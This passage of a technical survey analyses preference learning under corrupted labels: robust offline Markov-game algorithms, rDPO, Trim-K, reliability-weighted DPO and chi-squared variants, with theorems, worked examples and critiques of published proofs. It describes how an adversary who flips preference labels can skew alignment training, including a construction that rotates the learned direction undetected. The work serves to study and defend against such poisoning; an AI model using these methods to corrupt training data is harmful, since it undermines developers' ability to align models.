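Unilateral coverage is a stronger condition than it looks, because agent i may deviate to any policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that if one player's policy is fixed, unilateral coverage becomes uniform coverage for the other. With n = 1, the condition therefore requires data that cover every policy, whereas the single-agent √ε theorem is meant for data that cover only the target policy.

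### Minimizing an estimated gap

Under uniform coverage, the learner fits each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood on half of the records. The single-agent error bound then gives a ball around each estimate that contains the true parameter with high probability. For every state and joint action, the ball determines a highest and a lowest plausible reward. Using the other half of the records, the learner works backwards from the last step with robust regressions and computes, for every product policy π and agent i,

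- an upper estimate of the value of the agent's best response to π₋ᵢ, from the highest rewards;
- a lower estimate of the agent's value under π, from the lowest rewards.

The estimated gap is the sum over agents of the upper estimate minus the lower one, and the learner returns the policy π̃ that minimizes it. Apart from regression errors, the estimated gap is never below the true one. Uniform coverage makes all the estimates accurate, so the estimated gap is small at a true equilibrium, and the estimated gap of π̃ is no larger.

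Theorem 3.1 of Nika and colleagues makes this precise. Let ξ_R and ξ_P be the uniform coverage constants for reward differences and for the features at each step. If ξ_R ≥ 5ε, N is at least of order H^(3/2)·(d + log(n/δ))/ε², and rewards have no noise, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Gap(π̃) ≤ O( Hn · [ exp(H + √log(n/(2δε)))/ξ_R + H√d/ξ_P ] · ε + H²n·√poly(d)/(ξ_P√N) ).

The rate is near-linear in ε, as it is for one agent. The factor exp(H) is of the same order as the link constant κ when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The paper's summary table omits this factor and the H√d in the planning term.

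The number of agents also affects the bound through the feature dimension d. If every joint action has its own feature, ten agents with two actions each need 1,024 features per state. d grows much more slowly if each agent's action contributes separately to the features.

The algorithm is impractical because it has to evaluate every product policy. If three agents each have two actions in each of ten states, there are about a billion deterministic joint policies for a single step, and infinitely many randomized ones.

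### A substitute for the gradient

Under unilateral coverage, the learner replaces each ball with the likelihood-based confidence set Θᵢ from the previous section and must guard against the worst parameter in that set.

Mandal and colleagues did this for one agent at a rate of √ε with a primal-dual planner. Their planner relies on the visit probabilities of all policies forming a convex set, but those of product policies in a game do not form one. For instance, averaging the drivers' two equilibria gives the shared coin toss, which is not a product policy. Each agent's best response also changes whenever another agent's policy does. According to Nika and colleagues, no comparable primal-dual theory exists for Markov games.

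They instead pick one reward parameter per agent by projected gradient ascent and then minimize the estimated gap for those rewards. The ascent is meant to find parameters that make the gap of the equilibrium π* as large as possible. For agent i, the slope of this gap is

gᵢ = (average features under the agent's best deviation) − (average features under π*).

The learner knows neither of these policies. It therefore climbs in the direction

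v = (average features under μ₀) − (average features under μ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the policies that generated the data. Robust mean estimation gives v to within order √ε. After each of T₁ steps the learner moves to the nearest point of Θᵢ, and at the end it averages the points it visited. The final search again covers every product policy, and widens the estimated gap of those whose features are rare in the data.

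The bound in Theorem 4.1 is

Gap(π̃) ≤ Õ( (√C + 1/√T₁) · [ H^(5/2)·n·d^(3/4)·√ε + H²n·√(poly(d)/N) ] ).

### Does the substitute work?

The direction v does not depend on θ, so the ascent always pushes θ the same way. v is also the same for every agent, even those with opposite interests. The learner is in effect looking for the parameter under which μ₀ outperforms μ₁ by the most, which has no particular connection with the Nash gap. In the set-up of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, one policy generates both trajectories of each pair, so v is zero and the ascent stays at its random starting point, apart from estimation error.

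The proof's claim about this step is still correct. Under unilateral coverage, the data cover π* and every one-agent deviation from it, so the single-agent bound on the reward error applies to all these policies. Any two parameters θ and θ′ in Θᵢ therefore give nearly the same value for each policy relative to μ₁. For large N, the two values differ by at most order κ√(CHε)·d^(1/4). Since gᵢ is the difference between the average features of two such policies, gᵢᵀ(θ − θ′) is at most twice that bound. So v can replace gᵢ only because the coverage assumption makes the gap of π* nearly constant across Θᵢ. Any other direction whose effect is equally small across Θᵢ would also work, including zero. The learner could therefore skip the ascent and use any member of Θᵢ, which would remove the term 1/√T₁ from the bound.

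### The policy that the data need not cover

The rest of the proof needs a small gap for the returned policy π̃, not for π*. A lemma shows that π̃ has a small gap under the parameter θ̂ that the ascent produced, because π̃ minimizes the estimated gap for θ̂. The first line of the final argument then applies this lemma under the true parameter θ*, where π̃ need not be the minimizer. The assumptions don't require the data to cover π̃.

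A two-step game shows what can go wrong. At each step, two agents each earn 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other does. In equilibrium, both always cooperate. Every joint action has its own feature. In 70% of the recorded trajectories, both agents defect at both steps. The rest are spread across all sequences in which at most one agent defects per step, so unilateral coverage holds.

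In the data, joint defection occurs at both steps or neither, so the comparisons reveal its total reward over the two steps but not how that total is divided between them. The confidence sets therefore include a reward of 1 for joint defection at the first step and −1 at the second. Under these rewards, defecting together at the first step and cooperating at the second is an equilibrium. The allowance for rare features even favours this policy over the true equilibrium, because joint defection is the most common behaviour in the data. The ascent starts at random, so it can end at such a parameter, in which case the learner returns this policy. Under the true rewards, each agent would gain 0.5 by cooperating at the first step, so the Nash gap is 1, however small ε and however large N.

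The learner can avoid this by taking the worst case separately for each policy it considers:

Ĝ(π) = Σᵢ max over θ in Θᵢ of [ upper estimate of the best-response value under θ − lower estimate of Vᵢ(π) under θ ].

Let π̂ minimize Ĝ. The true parameters lie in the confidence sets with high probability, so the true gap of π̂ is at most Ĝ(π̂), which is at most Ĝ(π*). Unilateral coverage bounds Ĝ(π*), because all parameters in Θᵢ nearly agree about π* and its deviations. For large N this gives

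Gap(π̂) ≤ Õ( n · [ H²d√(Cε) + κ√(CHε)·d^(1/4) ] ).

This is n times the sum of the R-LSVI planning error and the reward error from the single-agent analysis. The bound in Theorem 4.1 omits κ, although κ appears in the proof. The planning errors in that proof also add up to H²d rather than H^(5/2)d^(3/4), and H²d is larger when d exceeds H².

A learner that can search all policies can therefore achieve the √ε rate without a primal-dual method or a gradient. The algorithm of Zhang, Wang and colleagues for clean data also includes reward uncertainty in the estimated gap, but it takes the highest and lowest rewards separately. Using the same θ for both values is better because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of rewards.

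### Replacing the search with Optimistic Hedge

Nika and colleagues settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium to avoid the search over policies. Their third algorithm chooses the reward parameters as before and then works backwards from the last step. At each state, the agents repeatedly play a one-step game based on the current value estimates. Each agent keeps two probability distributions over its actions, one for its policy and one for its best deviation. After every round, Hedge multiplies each action's weight by an exponential of its payoff. The optimistic version also uses the latest payoffs as a prediction of the next ones, which speeds up convergence. The average joint play over T₂ rounds is approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium.

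Theorem 5.1 bounds the gap, now with correlated policies allowed, by

Õ( (√C + 1/√T₁) · [ H^(5/2)·n·d^(3/4)·√ε + H²n·√poly(d)/√N ] + Hn²/T₂ ).

The pseudocode needs two corrections. It computes the payoffs once, against the other agents' random initial policies, but it has to update them in every round. Otherwise, if one driver initially favours left and the other right, each adapts to the other's starting policy, and they end up on conflicting sides. Its update also lacks the prediction step. Without that step, the algorithm is ordinary Hedge, whose standard bound shrinks like 1/√T₂ rather than 1/T₂.

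The running time includes a term (nd)^(log(1/ε)), which is about 40 billion for two agents, 100 features and ε = 1%. This term comes from the robust covariance estimate computed before the trimmed fit. Plain maximum likelihood satisfies the same likelihood bound without that estimate, so the term seems avoidable.

The gap in the proof is harder to repair here. This algorithm also plans with a single reward parameter per agent, and its proof uses a bound established for π* as if it held for the returned policy. Taking the worst case over Θᵢ for each policy would bring back the search that Hedge was meant to replace. This worst case also does not fit a method that handles one step at a time, because the comparisons constrain a trajectory's total reward and so link the parameters of different steps. There is therefore a sound argument for the √ε rate with the exhaustive search, but not yet with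 an efficient algorithm.

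## What do robust forms of DPO guarantee when the features are linear?

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a confidence set or a planner, so a wrong label affects the policy directly. In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues gave the first bound on the suboptimality gap of DPO with unreliable labels. They assume that labels are flipped at random with a known probability ε, which is the weakest of the four corruption models. A year later Zhou and colleagues extended the analysis to strong corruption of labels. The performance bounds in both papers are for one-step problems and log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θᵀφ).

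### A loss that cancels random flips

For one comparison, let z be β times the log-ratio difference in the DPO loss, so that σ(z) is the probability the policy implies for the recorded label. The DPO loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and reversing the label turns it into ℓ(−z). The learner can look for a combination aℓ(z) + bℓ(−z) whose average over the flips equals the loss on the clean label. If z refers to the clean label, this average is

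[(1−ε)a + εb]·ℓ(z) + [(1−ε)b + εa]·ℓ(−z).

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving for a and b gives the corrected loss

ℓ_ε(z) = [ (1−ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z) ] / (1−2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues call training with this loss robust DPO, or rDPO. The loss is unbiased, meaning that for every policy, its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. At ε = 10%, it gives the recorded label a weight of 1.125 and the reversed label a weight of −0.125. The derivation doesn't depend on the logistic function, so the same correction works for reward models and other losses on pairs.

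Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss is ℓ(z) − kz, with k = ε/(1−2ε). DPO weights each update by σ(−z), the probability the policy implies for the opposite label, and the correction adds the constant k to this weight.

The table shows the weights for a clean label that the policy already gives a probability of 95%, with ε = 10%. Positive weights move the policy towards the clean label.

| Loss | Label intact | Label flipped | Average over flips |
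|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.13 |
| rDPO | 0.175 | −1.075 | 0.05 |

On clean data, DPO would update the policy with weight 0.05, and rDPO matches this on average. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels moves the policy in the wrong direction because the rare flipped labels get large weights. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the loss for the reversed label, whereas rDPO subtracts it. Adding it makes the policy less confident and increases the bias. In the one-feature example from the first section, where the true parameter is 1, randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduces the DPO estimate to 0.78 and the conservative DPO estimate to 0.61.

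rDPO takes an even larger step in the wrong direction than DPO when a label is flipped, and it is correct only on average. The price is extra noise. The flips give the loss on one comparison a standard deviation of |z|·√(ε(1−ε))/(1−2ε), which is 0.375|z| at ε = 10% and about 2.4|z| at ε = 40%.

The linear term also removes the loss's lower bound, since ℓ(z) is never negative but ℓ(z) − kz falls without limit as z grows. If similar comparisons agree with each other more than a fraction 1−ε of the time, no finite parameter minimizes the loss. If each prompt appears only once in the training data, a large network can fit every label separately, so only early stopping or another constraint keeps z finite. The theory avoids this problem by bounding the norm of θ by a constant B.

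### The first guarantee and its rate

Let Σ̂ be the average of xxᵀ over the dataset, where x is the feature difference, and write ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv). Under this norm with M = Σ̂, an error counts for little in directions that the data rarely show. Theorem 4.2 of Chowdhury and colleagues bounds the error of the rDPO estimate for log-linear policies by

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ̂+λI} ≤ O( κ/(β(1−2ε)) · √(d/N) + B√λ ),

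where κ is the link constant and λ > 0 is a number that the analysis is free to choose. The theorem also covers smooth neural networks, but the bound then contains a term from the network's curvature that remains however much data the learner has, even if the labels are clean.

Theorem 4.4 converts the error into lost reward. If rewards are at most r_max, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ r_max·√(C_Π/2)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ̂+λI},

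provided that λ is at least of order √(d·log(d/δ)/N). Here C_Π is the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class, so the data have to cover every policy that the learner might choose. To keep it finite, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the reference policy's features vary in every direction. The covariance matrix they print for this assumption also counts variation between prompts, which says nothing about how two responses to the same prompt differ. The proof needs the variation within prompts.

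The target π* in this theorem maximizes the objective with the KL penalty, not the reward alone. In the one-feature example with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, π* chooses the worse response 26.9% of the time.

The abstract by Chowdhury and colleagues gives a rate of √(d/N), but Zhou and colleagues report that the paper proves only N^(−1/4) in general. The theorem supports the slower rate, because it requires λ to be of order √(d/N), which makes the term B√λ of order B·(d/N)^(1/4). With 100 features and a million comparisons, (d/N)^(1/4) is 0.1 and √(d/N) is 0.01. The text after the theorem also states the slower rate, then drops the B√λ term when Σ̂ is invertible.

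However, the slower term disappears when N is large under the paper's coverage assumption, which is that the feature differences vary by at least ξ in every direction. Once N exceeds the order of d/ξ², up to a logarithm, Σ̂ is close to the true covariance in every direction, and the proof works with λ = 0. For 100 features and ξ = 1%, d/ξ² is a million.

Zhou and colleagues remove the slower term without requiring this, and without changing the rDPO algorithm. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the difference between Σ̂ and the true covariance, which is a crude comparison in directions with little variation. Zhou and colleagues bound the ratio instead, so a λ of order (d/N)·log N is enough and the whole error shrinks like N^(−1/2), up to logarithms.

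Random flips increase the sampling error by a factor of 1/(1−2ε), so the learner needs 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data for the same accuracy. That is 1.6 times as much at ε = 10% and 25 times as much at ε = 40%.

An unbiased loss turns out to be unnecessary for this rate. The learner could instead fit the probability of the noisy label itself,

(1−ε)·σ(z) + ε·σ(−z),

by ordinary maximum likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. But a loss can have the wrong value and still have its minimum in the right place. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that this estimator also reaches a near-optimal rate, with the same factor of 1/(1−2ε).

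Its loss on one comparison never exceeds log(1/ε), so a flipped label on a pair that the policy ranks confidently has limited influence. In the example from the table, the flipped label would get a weight of 0.27, compared with 1.075 under rDPO. Unlike the rDPO loss, however, this bounded loss is not convex in θ, so the best fit may be harder to find.

### When the flips are not random

With one feature, rDPO amounts to the win-rate correction from the first section. If the observed win rate is q, the estimate satisfies σ(θ) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table applies this formula with ε = 10% to several kinds of data, all with a true parameter of 1.

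| Data | Observed win rate | DPO estimate | rDPO estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.685 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No corruption | 0.731 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Huber corruption, downward | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Huber corruption, upward | 0.758 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Strong label corruption, downward | 0.631 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Strong label corruption, upward | 0.831 | 1.59 | 2.36 |

Random flips move the win rate towards one half, and the correction undoes them exactly by moving it back. The correction also helps when an adversary lowers the win rate, because that too moves the rate towards one half. But when an adversary raises the rate, the correction moves it even further from one half, and the error more than doubles, from 0.59 to 1.36. A learner that relied on the rDPO estimate would then accept a known penalty of 2 to gain one unit of the feature, which is worth only 1.

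The result can be worse when the better option truly wins 80% of the time and the adversary raises the observed rate to 90%. DPO then estimates 2.20 instead of the true 1.39, while the rDPO loss has no minimum, so its estimate increases to whatever limit the learner has set.

### One regression for both routes

Reward learning and DPO both start from the logistic regression described in the first section, so Zhou and colleagues can analyse strong corruption of labels for both at once. Code the label yᵢ as 1 if the second option won and 0 if it lost. Their estimator minimizes

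−(1/N) Σᵢ [ log(1 − σ(θᵀxᵢ)) + yᵢ·θᵀxᵢ ]

over parameters of limited length. If someone has also flipped the labels at random with a known probability η to protect the annotators' privacy, the estimator replaces yᵢ by (yᵢ − η)/(1 − 2η). The result is exactly the rDPO loss.

Without privacy noise, the loss is the ordinary logistic loss. So when an adversary is the only source of corruption, the guarantees apply to plain maximum likelihood or, for the direct route, to DPO with a limit on the length of θ. The theorems bound how much corruption can harm these methods, but they do not provide a defence that reduces the harm.

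**The reward route.** Proposition 4.2 covers two ways of using the estimate θ̂. A greedy learner chooses the response with the highest fitted reward and has a gap of at most 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖. A pessimistic learner keeps every parameter within a distance Γ of θ̂, measured in the norm of Σ̂ + λI, and plans for the worst of them. Let m be the average features of the target policy minus those of the reference policy. If the set contains the true parameter, the gap is at most

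2Γ·‖m‖_{(Σ̂+λI)⁻¹}.

This set is safe to use because the adversary can change only labels, not Σ̂. The learner still needs an upper bound on ε to choose Γ.

Subtracting the reference policy's features matters because the norm can otherwise grow as fast as √N in a direction the data don't cover, cancelling the benefit of more data. Some earlier bounds for clean data allow any vector in place of these features, including zero.

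Corollary 4.4 replaces the norm by a coverage coefficient. If C is the target policy's relative condition number, the gap is at most 2√3·Γ·√(dC). The factor √d is avoidable. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so for every direction v,

(mᵀv)² ≤ C·vᵀΣ_diff v,

which bounds the norm by √(3C) instead of √(3dC). With 100 features, this makes the guarantee ten times stronger.

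**The direct route.** For DPO, the learner divides the regression estimate by β and adds the reference policy's parameters to get its own policy. Proposition 4.6 bounds the gap by

√(3/2)·B·Γ·√C_Π.

The proof bounds the lost reward by the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy. For log-linear policies, this divergence is half the squared parameter error, weighted by the feature covariance of some policy between the two. That policy isn't known in advance, so the bound uses the worst one in the class.

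In this setting C_Π is always finite, because every log-linear policy gives every response positive probability. If all parameter vectors have length at most B, then C_Π is at most e^(8B). This bound is of little practical use, since it is already about 9 million for B = 2.

### How much corrupted labels can change the estimate

Without privacy noise, Theorem 5.4 of Zhou and colleagues gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

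‖θ̂ − θ‖_{Σ̂+λI} ≤ c·( κ√ε + κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/N) + B′√λ ),

where θ is the true regression parameter, B′ limits its length and c is a constant. With a suitable λ, the last two terms are of order κ√(d/N) and vanish as N grows. The first remains.

The square root of ε appears because the adversary can choose which labels to change. Each altered label shifts the average gradient of the loss by ±xᵢ/N. In any direction v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total shift to √ε times the root-mean-square of xᵀv. The curvature of the loss is at least Σ̂/κ, so the estimate moves by at most about κ√ε in this norm.

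The rare-feature example shows that such a shift can occur. If only 1% of the comparisons show the feature and ε is 1%, the adversary can cause an error of 1 in the feature's parameter. In the norm of Σ̂, this error has size √0.01 × 1 = 0.1, which is √ε.

Uniform coverage gives a better rate, for the same reason as in the earlier argument for bounded features. Theorem 5.7 bounds the error in θ̂ by a term of order κε/ξ plus a sampling term of order κ/(ξ√N).

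Combining the estimation bounds with the propositions gives the following guarantees against strong corruption of labels. The table leaves out constants and sampling terms.

| Method | Coverage | Gap due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, greedy | Uniform, with constant ξ | κε/ξ |
| Reward model, pessimistic | Finite C for the target policy | κ√(dCε) as printed, κ√(Cε) without the avoidable factor |
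| DPO | C_Π, for every policy in the class | κB√(C_Π·ε) |

Under uniform coverage, where the data vary in every direction, the same results show that DPO can also have a corruption term proportional to ε. A log-linear policy's feature covariance is at most 1 in every direction, so the KL divergence is at most half the squared length of the parameter error. Inserting the bound from Theorem 5.7 gives a gap of order κBε/ξ.

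### Why tampering after privacy noise does more harm

With randomized response, a privacy parameter sets the probability η of flipping a label. A parameter of 1 gives η = 26.9%. An adversary could change labels before or after these flips, and the order matters.

If the adversary acts before the random flips, the flips dilute false and true labels alike, and the correction (y − η)/(1 − 2η) restores both to their original strength. If the adversary acts after the flips, its changes are not diluted, but the correction still magnifies them. Changing a label from 0 to 1 then raises its corrected value by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 2.16 for a privacy parameter of 1 and 4.1 for a parameter of 0.5.

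In the one-feature example, suppose a strong adversary changes 10% of all labels from wins to losses. If it does so before the privacy noise is added, the estimate is 0.54, the same as without the noise. If it does so afterwards, the estimate falls to 0.06.

The bounds of Zhou and colleagues show the same pattern. The privacy noise multiplies the sampling term by 1/(1 − 2η) whether the adversary acts before or after the noise is added, but it multiplies the corruption term only when the adversary acts after. The same algorithm achieves both bounds and does not require the order as input. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the full factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage, and that its square root might be enough when coverage is weaker.

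### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang and colleagues try to reduce the damage from at most K chosen label flips. Reversing a label shifts the gradient by βv, where v is the feature difference, and the length of this shift, β‖v‖, is the same whichever label the dataset contains. Their Trim-K method computes this length for every comparison, removes the K comparisons with the largest values, and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version gives these comparisons small weights instead of removing them.

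Their theorems compare the result with the policy that ordinary DPO would have learned from the clean dataset. This comparison needs no assumption about how people choose, but it also says nothing about the true reward. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the sorted scores. The trimmed gradient differs from the clean DPO gradient by at most

(K·s_{K+1} + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + K·s_{K+1}/(N−K).

The fraction with denominator N bounds the bias from discarding data that may have been clean, and the other fraction bounds the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons. Their sum, divided by the curvature of the trimmed loss, bounds the distance between the two parameter vectors at every step of training, as long as training stays within a bounded region. K must be at least the true number of flips.

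This explicit bound for Trim-K is never better than the bound for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO removes nothing, so K flips shift its gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, and that sum already appears in the bound for Trim-K. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and K is 1,000. The bound is then 0.20 for ordinary DPO and about 0.31 for Trim-K.

Trimming can still help in practice. The surviving flips account for only 0.06 of the 0.31, and the rest is a worst-case allowance for the discarded comparisons. If the clean gradients of these discarded comparisons resemble those of the remaining comparisons, the actual bias is small. But the defender cannot check this without clean labels. Comparisons with large feature differences are also the most informative about θ.

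### Can the learner find the flipped labels?

Another approach is to identify the wrong labels and reverse them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) first establishes how far this is possible when each comparison has a single label.

Suppose a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Even if the learner knows the true reward difference D between the two responses, any rule for detecting the flip errs with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|D|), which is 26.9% when |D| = 1 and 1.8% when |D| = 4. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, only 23% of the labels that favour the worse response are flipped when |D| = 1, and the rest are honest choices. When |D| = 4, 86% are flipped.

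To find every flipped label among N comparisons, the reward differences have to grow with N. Luo and colleagues prove that slightly more than log N is enough. If a fixed share of the comparisons has bounded reward differences and half of all labels are flipped at random, the probability that any method finds every flipped label tends to zero. For 10,000 comparisons, log N is 9.2, and at that reward difference annotators would prefer the worse response only once in 10,000 times. The link constant κ is then at least about N, so the bounds of Zhou and colleagues are uninformative under the conditions that make complete detection possible.

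Reliability-Weighted DPO gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w·σ(z) + (1−w)·σ(−z).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the comparison irrelevant, and 0 reverses its label. The algorithm starts from a DPO fit and then alternates between two steps:

- It compares each label with the current policy, after dividing z by a robust measure of its spread. Labels that the policy supports or only mildly contradicts keep a weight of exactly 1. A stronger contradiction reduces the weight, possibly to 0.
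- It trains the policy again with these weights.

A penalty on −log w keeps most weights at 1. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so it stays finite even for a complete reversal.

The main theorems show that, as N grows, the direction of the estimated parameter and the average weight both converge to the truth, even if a fixed share of the labels is flipped. The algorithm also reverses nearly all the flipped labels and leaves nearly all the others alone. This needs strong assumptions:

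- The reward is linear in a fixed number of features, and the typical reward difference grows faster than log N.
- Few comparisons are close calls.
- Each label is either intact or fully reversed. The choice of which labels to reverse may depend on the features but not on the labels themselves, which excludes the strong adversary.
- The initial DPO fit already points in the right direction.

The theorem relies heavily on the last assumption, under which the direction is already correct before the algorithm assigns any weights. It shows only that a fixed number of rounds preserves this direction while correcting the weights, not that further rounds improve it. It also does not guarantee the length of the parameter vector, which determines how strongly the policy prefers one response to another. This length can be estimated only from close comparisons, where a flipped label looks like an honest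 disagreement.

Luo and colleagues note that DPO should find the right direction if the flips are independent of the features and the features are distributed symmetrically. But a minority of well-chosen flips can make it find the wrong one. Suppose the feature differences are uniform on a ball and the adversary reverses every label on which the true direction and some false direction disagree. When reward differences are large, the corrupted labels look almost exactly like honest labels from someone with the false preferences. Flipping 10% of the labels is enough to rotate the apparent direction by 18 degrees. The initial fit adopts the false direction, so the recorded labels appear reliable and the reweighting leaves them in place.

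The theorems also require the method to start reducing weights at very mild contradictions, milder than in any configuration the paper tests. A separate result allows a larger fixed threshold if the penalty makes it easy enough to fully reverse a comparison. Neither the theorems nor this result covers the settings of the paper's language-model runs, because those settings reduce the weights of suspicious comparisons without reversing them.

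## Can direct methods be protected without linear features?

The guarantees in the previous section assume log-linear policies, and those for DPO also require data that cover every policy in the class. A language model whose layers all change during training is not log-linear, and no realistic dataset covers everything it could learn to do. Two changes to the DPO loss remove both restrictions but require other assumptions. χPO changes how the loss measures departures from the reference policy, so the data need to cover only the target policy. Square χPO also bounds the penalty for any single label.

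### Why DPO needs data on every policy

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of the compared responses only through their ratio. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B about half the time each and response C once in 10,000 times, and no comparison in the dataset contains C. Even with clean labels, a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B then has the same loss as one that gives C 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly between A and B.

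*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail unless the data have global coverage, which means that no policy's probability of giving any response exceeds a fixed multiple of the reference policy's. The two-stage route needs weaker coverage if the learner samples from the policy during training. The learner can use these samples to measure the KL divergence from the reference policy, so the data have to cover only policies within some KL distance of it. DPO is derived from the same KL penalty but never samples from the policy, and the paper shows that the policy it learns can have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

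DPO's implicit reward is also logarithmic in the policy's probabilities, so a large departure from the reference policy can imply only a modest difference in reward. With β = 0.05, the policy that gives C 99% of the time implies that C's reward is only 0.69 higher than A's. This gap is plausible if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner has no reason to rule the policy out.

### Pessimism through the link function

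Let z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Huang and colleagues replace DPO's log z by

φ(z) = z + log z,

and minimize

−log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ),

where z_w belongs to the preferred response and z_l to the rejected one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. Under this formula, the policy that favours C implies a reward for C about 496 higher than A's. The loss on A and B still cannot distinguish the two policies, but the learner can now exclude this one because it implies an impossible reward.

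The extra z comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(z − 1)²].

The concentrability of π, which is the average of π/π_ref over π's own responses, equals 1 + 2D_χ², so the penalty is larger for policies that the data cover less well. With the χ² penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the formula that recovers rewards from probabilities then fails. The KL term prevents this. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee is the same for any positive KL weight up to the weight of the χ² term.

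The KL penalty allows much larger departures from the reference policy than the penalty with the χ² term. Under the KL penalty, the best policy can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times more likely than it is under the reference policy. With the χ² term, the limit is of order 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are about 485 million and 21.

To see how this replaces a confidence set, let e be the root-mean-square error of the implied reward differences on pairs drawn from the reference policy. For another policy π with concentrability C_π, the average error is at most of order e√C_π. In a bound for DPO, the learned policy's own concentrability appears, and it may be enormous. The χPO policy π̂, by contrast, maximizes its own implicit reward minus the penalty. The proof can therefore subtract the penalty from the error:

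e√C_π̂ − βC_π̂/2 ≤ e²/(2β).

The right-hand side does not depend on C_π̂. The penalty also makes the target policy look worse, adding a term of order βC*, where C* is the target's concentrability. Choosing β proportional to e/√C* balances the two terms and gives a suboptimality gap of order e√C*.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and two possible reward functions, which differ only in which of two rare responses is good. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears. The learner may then fit the wrong reward function. The table shows the resulting policies for β = 0.05.

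| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | almost 0 | 0.03% |

DPO falls short of always giving the safe response by 0.48, and χPO by 0.003. DPO makes the safe response less likely than it was before training, even though annotators usually preferred it. Raising β to 0.145 would reduce DPO's shortfall here to about 0.03. But Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which DPO does badly at every β, and adding a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses does not fix this.

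The labels in this example are clean, but each rare response appears in about one comparison on average, so a strong adversary could make the wrong reward function fit better by altering only a few labels. χPO limits how much the learner can lose by acting on such a reward function.

### A bounded loss for wrong labels

In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues keep the new link function but replace the logarithmic loss with a squared one. If p is the probability that the policy implies for the recorded label, the logarithmic loss is −log p and the squared loss is (1 − p)², known in forecasting as the Brier score. If an adversary flips the label on a pair that the policy ranks correctly with 99% confidence, then p = 0.01.

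| Probability of the recorded label | Logarithmic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.9998 |

A corrupted label can add at most 1 to the squared loss, however confident the policy is. It also affects training less under the squared loss than under the logarithmic loss. At p = 0.01, the flipped label's weight in the gradient is 0.02 for the squared loss and 0.99 for the logarithmic loss.

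This does not always improve the estimate. In the first section's one-feature example, all comparisons are alike, so both losses reproduce the observed win rate and corruption harms them equally. The squared loss helps when one parameter has to fit different kinds of comparison. Suppose half the comparisons have a feature difference of 1 and half have a difference of 4, the true parameter is 1, and 10% of labels flip at random. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.55 under the logarithmic loss and 0.60 under the squared loss.

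However, the squared loss also gives little weight to correct labels that contradict a confident policy, so training that starts from a confidently wrong policy may take a long time to recover.

### The guarantees

The theorems for Square χPO concern one-step problems and a finite policy class Π. Let M be the largest difference in implicit reward that any policy in Π assigns to two responses to the same prompt, and define

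K = e^(2R)·(M/R)·√C*.

The factor e^(2R) serves as the link constant κ because clipped reward differences can reach 2R. M can be as small as 2R if the learner removes every policy that implies larger differences.

**Random flipping.** If labels flip with a known probability ε, the learner codes them as ±1 and multiplies them by 1/(1−2ε) before computing the squared loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of order

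K/(1−2ε) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N).

This shrinks to zero as N grows, whereas the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues for neural networks does not.

**Huber label corruption.** The 2025 theorem of Zhou and colleagues bounds the gap by order

K·[ √(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + √ε ].

Weng and colleagues proved in a paper at ICML 2026 that the same algorithm achieves

K·[ √(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + ε ].

At ε = 1%, this reduces the corruption term from 0.1K to 0.01K without any change to the training procedure. If privacy noise comes before the corruption, this term is larger by the same factor as in the linear case.

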